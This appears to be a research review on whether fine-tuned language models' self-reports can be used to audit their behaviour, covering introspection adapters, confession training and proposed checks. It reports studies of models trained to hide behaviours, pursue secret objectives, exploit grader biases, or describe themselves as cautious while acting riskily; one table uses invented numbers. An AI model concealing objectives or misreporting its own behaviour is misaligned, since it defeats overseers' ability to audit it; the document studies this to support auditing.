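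### Transfer in only one direction

Suppose that training a model on actions changed its self-description, but training it on self-description didn't change its actions. This wouldn't show that the two depend on separate features, because a shared feature could produce the same result if self-descriptions are easier to change than actions.

In the first section's two-dimensional example, the action depended on the component along (0.6, 0.8) and the self-description on the component along (1, 0). If the self-description were three times as sensitive, it would change by the dot product with (3, 0), but the angle between the two directions would stay the same.

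| Goal of training | Smallest update that achieves it | Change in the other output |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the action by 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | Self-description rises by 1.8 |
| Raise the self-description by 1 | (0.33, 0) | Action rises by 0.2 |

Transfer from actions to statements is nine times as large as transfer from statements to actions, although the overlap is the same in both directions. A possible explanation is that training on statements ends before it has changed the shared part of the model very much. One could test this by training on statements for longer, or with a larger penalty for moderate answers, and checking whether the model's actions eventually change.

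Training on statements may also teach a model to say "I am cautious" through a change late in its computation that affects only its words, while training on cautious choices would have to change something earlier, which the self-description also uses. The feature behind the actions would then influence the self-description, but a newly learned self-description wouldn't influence the actions.

The opposite pattern, in which changing what a model says about itself changes what it does but not the reverse, would suggest that the model might use its beliefs about itself as premises when it decides what to do, but can't report habits it learns from practice. The consciousness experiment shows how a claim could work as a premise, at least for stated preferences.

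The existing studies can't establish either pattern. The gambling experiments and the belief experiments used different models, dispositions and kinds of data. Xu and colleagues tested the same questions in both directions but found poor transfer each way, and they measured only outputs. Weckauff and colleagues examined activations in their six original harmful models and found that probes for harmful behavior and for self-ratings didn't reliably predict each other's targets. Probes can fail this way just because the prompts differ, and the analysis didn't cover the models with consciousness training.

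The belief directions are the most practical thing to test next, because researchers already know that they change what a model says about itself. Someone could repeat the removal test proposed earlier for the gambling model, this time removing the direction for "incapable" from a Llama model and measuring how often it answers "I don't know" to questions it can answer. If the removal changed only the model's questionnaire answers, the training must have altered its actions through another pathway.

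## Can a fine-tuned model's account of itself be used to check its behavior?

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary job, such as customer support, can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Running safety benchmarks on every fine-tuned version is expensive, and asking the model about its own behavior would be cheaper. This works only if the model's answer changes whenever training changes the behavior.

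One test showing that fine-tuned models' self-reports match their behavior isn't enough to show that the reports can be used to check behavior. Suppose fine-tuning weakened refusals in 10 of 100 models, and all 100 report that their refusals are as strong as before. The reports are 90% accurate, but they miss all 10 models an auditor would need to find. Reports can also be accurate after one kind of training and wrong after another. For example, Qwen models identified as misaligned after training on bad financial advice but as aligned after training on bad legal advice.

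The accuracy of a fine-tuned model's self-reports can also depend on which layers were trained. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B on product choices, the model chose well but couldn't report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still chose well and its reports were much more accurate. An auditor who had validated the reports of a partially trained version would have been wrong to trust those of the fully trained one.

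Some models' self-reports are poor from the start. In a test described in *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 22 yes/no questions about hidden goals and trained behaviors to Llama 3.3 70B and to a version of it with a known hidden objective. Both gave unreliable answers, and the researchers concluded that simple self-reports would often contain too many errors for a real audit.

### Training a model to report what changed

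An introspection adapter is a LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviors, then trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its own. They could then attach the adapter to models that had not been used to train it.

In tests on 56 models that had learned to deny their hidden behaviors, an auditing agent equipped with the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Another model had learned to exploit the biases of the automated grader used in training. It reported 16 of its 52 behaviors with the adapter and two without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them.

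In these experiments, researchers had implanted the behaviors deliberately. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied the side effects of fine-tuning in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). They downloaded 213 publicly shared adapters, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B, trained for purposes such as medicine, translation and code. They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and another model scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They measured the side effect in each category as the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's.

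Both model families became riskier on average in many categories, with relatively large increases for Qwen in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Both became safer on copyright. In many categories, the variation between models was larger than the average shift, so an auditor can't predict one model's side effects from its family's average.

The researchers then asked each model whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in a given category. They compared four ways of getting an answer: the fine-tuned model on its own, a standard introspection adapter, a new adapter described below, and a probe trained on the model's activations while it read the question. As a baseline, they always guessed the most common label in the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

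| Test | Commonest label | Model alone | Probe | Standard adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories: Qwen | 64.6 | 12.9 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| New models, familiar categories: Gemma | 53.7 | 29.4 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories: Qwen | 43.7 | 26.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Familiar models, new categories: Gemma | 45.0 | 23.2 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
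| New models, new categories: Qwen | 48.4 | 22.3 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| New models, new categories: Gemma | 51.0 | 31.8 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The untrained reports scored below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. That score probably understates how well the models could describe themselves. An answer counted only if it contained exactly one of five set phrases, such as "slightly riskier", and the questions didn't list those phrases. The models also had to compare themselves with an original version they had no access to.

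The trained methods did best on familiar models in new categories, where they may have learned that a particular model was riskier in general. An auditor is more likely to face a new model and an unexpected kind of harm. In the test of that situation, the new adapter beat the baseline by 7.9 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. With 12 Qwen models and four categories, there were only 48 shifts to predict, so 7.9 points is about four shifts.

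Noise in the labels may have limited the scores. A shift of 0.08 was enough for a category to count as riskier, and three of the four new categories had 35 or fewer requests. In the smallest, which had 20, a one-point rise on two requests would change the label. Yoshida and colleagues report accuracy only for groups of categories, so an auditor can't tell from their results which kinds of harm a model reports most accurately.

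### Does the adapter produce a self-report?

The new adapter improves on the standard one partly by changing how the model computes its answer. Let W₀x be the output of a layer's original weights and Δh the amount that fine-tuning adds. With a standard introspection adapter, the layer's output is

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

The new adapter instead computes

h = W₀x + B[A₁N(W₀x); A₂N(Δh)]

where N rescales a vector and the brackets join two lists of eight numbers, one describing the original output and one describing the change. The fine-tuned model's own contribution, Δh, no longer enters the sum directly. It affects the answer only through those eight numbers, so the network that answers the auditor is no longer the network that acts. Adding Δh back to Qwen lowered the score for distinguishing all five labels in the hardest test from 32.5 to 26.6, although results varied a lot between training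 runs. The adapter may therefore work better as an instrument for reading Δh than as a way of letting the model speak for itself.

The probe's results support this interpretation. In several tests, the probe did about as well as the adapters without the model generating any text, and Yoshida and colleagues concede that classification accuracy alone doesn't show a clear practical advantage for introspection. The adapters' advantage is that they let the model write a report. In all six combinations of model family and test, a judge rated reports written with an adapter well above those the fine-tuned models wrote unaided.

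In Qwen, the best layer for reading side effects with a single-layer probe differed across the three tests. To find where the adapters' answers formed, the researchers took pairs of models, one safer and one riskier, and started each answer with "I became slightly". They then copied activations from one model to the other. Copying the outputs of late-layer MLPs had the largest effect on switching the answer between "safer" and "riskier".

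We would expect the model to choose the word there, so this result doesn't show where the information came from. The researchers also didn't test whether the same activations affected refusals. An adapter could learn that models trained on a certain kind of data usually become riskier, and produce a correct report without relying on whatever weakened the refusals.

### Training models to admit mistakes

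A different method trains the model to admit small errors. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model answers a school-level question incorrectly, and in the other half it answers correctly. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

In four longer tasks, a system prompt gave the model a secret objective, such as getting the user's email address, and told it to keep this confidential. Afterward the model was asked whether it had a hidden objective. Its answers were scored with F1, which is 1 when the model admits every hidden objective and never admits one it doesn't have. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task.

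The model usually didn't confess when it had no secret objective, so training had not simply taught it to confess. Li and colleagues give a false-admission rate of 0 to 1%, but their published counts for two of the tasks show 22 and 21 false admissions in 200 trials each, or about 11%. That rate is high for an audit in which most models have no secret objective, but far too low for a model that confesses indiscriminately.

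Another control used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong in the same way. One dataset trained the model to call its usual wrong answer false and the correct answer true. The other trained it to do the reverse, so that its replies matched what it apparently believed. Admissions of hidden objectives mostly disappeared after training on the first dataset, while training on the second largely restored them. A general habit of confessing should have developed equally in both cases, so the method seems to rely on the model's view of whether its answer was true.

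### What do the confessions depend on?

These controls don't show that the confessions depend on the processes behind the model's actions. The secret objective was in the prompt, so the model could report it by reading its instructions. Li and colleagues found that it reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had done it. The fine-tuned model could also report objectives from conversations produced by the original GPT-4.1, though less well. It hadn't taken the actions in those conversations, so it couldn't have been remembering how it chose them.

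The training may also have made the model less likely to obey system instructions. When these conflicted with a user's instructions, the model followed them 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some confessions may just reflect this change, because the secrecy instruction came from the system prompt and the questions came from the user. Li and colleagues think the change probably contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause.

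A better test would train the objective into the model's weights. Researchers would train one copy of a model to pursue a hidden objective and another on harmless data, then give both the same training in admitting errors. They would show each copy a suspicious conversation and an innocent one, with no secret instructions in either, and ask the copy whether it had a hidden objective. The table shows how often each copy would say yes under three explanations (all numbers are invented).

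| Objective in the weights | Conversation | Habit of confessing | Inference from the conversation | Link to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Innocent | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| No | Suspicious | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Yes | Innocent | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Yes | Suspicious | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The published experiment mainly compared cases like those in the top and bottom rows, where the last two explanations predict the same answers. Testing cases like those in the middle rows would distinguish the two explanations.

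Training a model to confess also changes the model being audited, because it updates the same weights the model uses for its normal work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes this problem and proposes training honest reporting into an adapter that is switched off while the model works. This keeps the training from changing the model's behavior, but the adapter might learn to infer that behavior from other clues.

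### Accurate reports that don't depend on the behavior

In their realignment study, Vaugrante and colleagues treat the models' self-ratings as a correlate of alignment that is worth reading alongside behavioral tests, not as proof of self-knowledge. They also note that their models had no incentive to hide anything.

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, generalizes the earlier point that an accurate report may not come from the state it describes. For any report that depends on an internal state, a mechanism that uses only the prompt could give the same answers with the same probabilities. Questioning the model would not distinguish the two, because their answers would differ only if someone changed the state while keeping the prompt the same.

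The paper's experiment asked three open models to predict what they would say if steered toward an emotion such as joy. When the prompt included example answers produced by steering toward a different emotion, such as anger, the predictions shifted toward the examples. The researchers measured this shift by subtracting a prediction's word overlap with the correct answer from its overlap with the wrong one. In Llama, the difference rose from −0.012 without examples to +0.114 with them.

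This shows how easily a prompt can influence a self-report, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuned models. The model making the prediction wasn't being steered, so the state it had to describe wasn't present. But the gambling model's leaning toward risk is in its weights when it rates itself, although the general argument still applies to it.

### Checks an auditor could run

The evidence supports validating models' self-reports separately for each kind of training. An auditor studying medical fine-tuning would collect models that became safer, became riskier or stayed the same after it, measure their behavior, and check whether their self-reports distinguish the three groups. The reports should predict behavior better than the best single answer applied to every model, and the auditor should repeat the comparison when the training method changes.

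If a model was fine-tuned with LoRA, the auditor can also vary its behavior by multiplying the adapter's output by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and measure refusals and self-reports at each setting. If refusals fall steadily while the self-report stays the same, the report cannot be used to detect that change. If both change together, they at least respond to the same update.

To test whether a model's self-report and its behavior depend on the same feature, an auditor has to change that feature. For refusals, the auditor could run the removal test proposed earlier for the refusal direction, with the same controls and without changing the wording of the questions. If both depend on that direction, the model's report should change along with its refusals.

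Passing this test would justify relying on the report only for changes that involve that direction. Kocielnik and colleagues made a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risk, so training could change behavior in ways the report doesn't reflect. The auditor would still need to test some models' behavior directly, especially after a new kind of fine-tuning.
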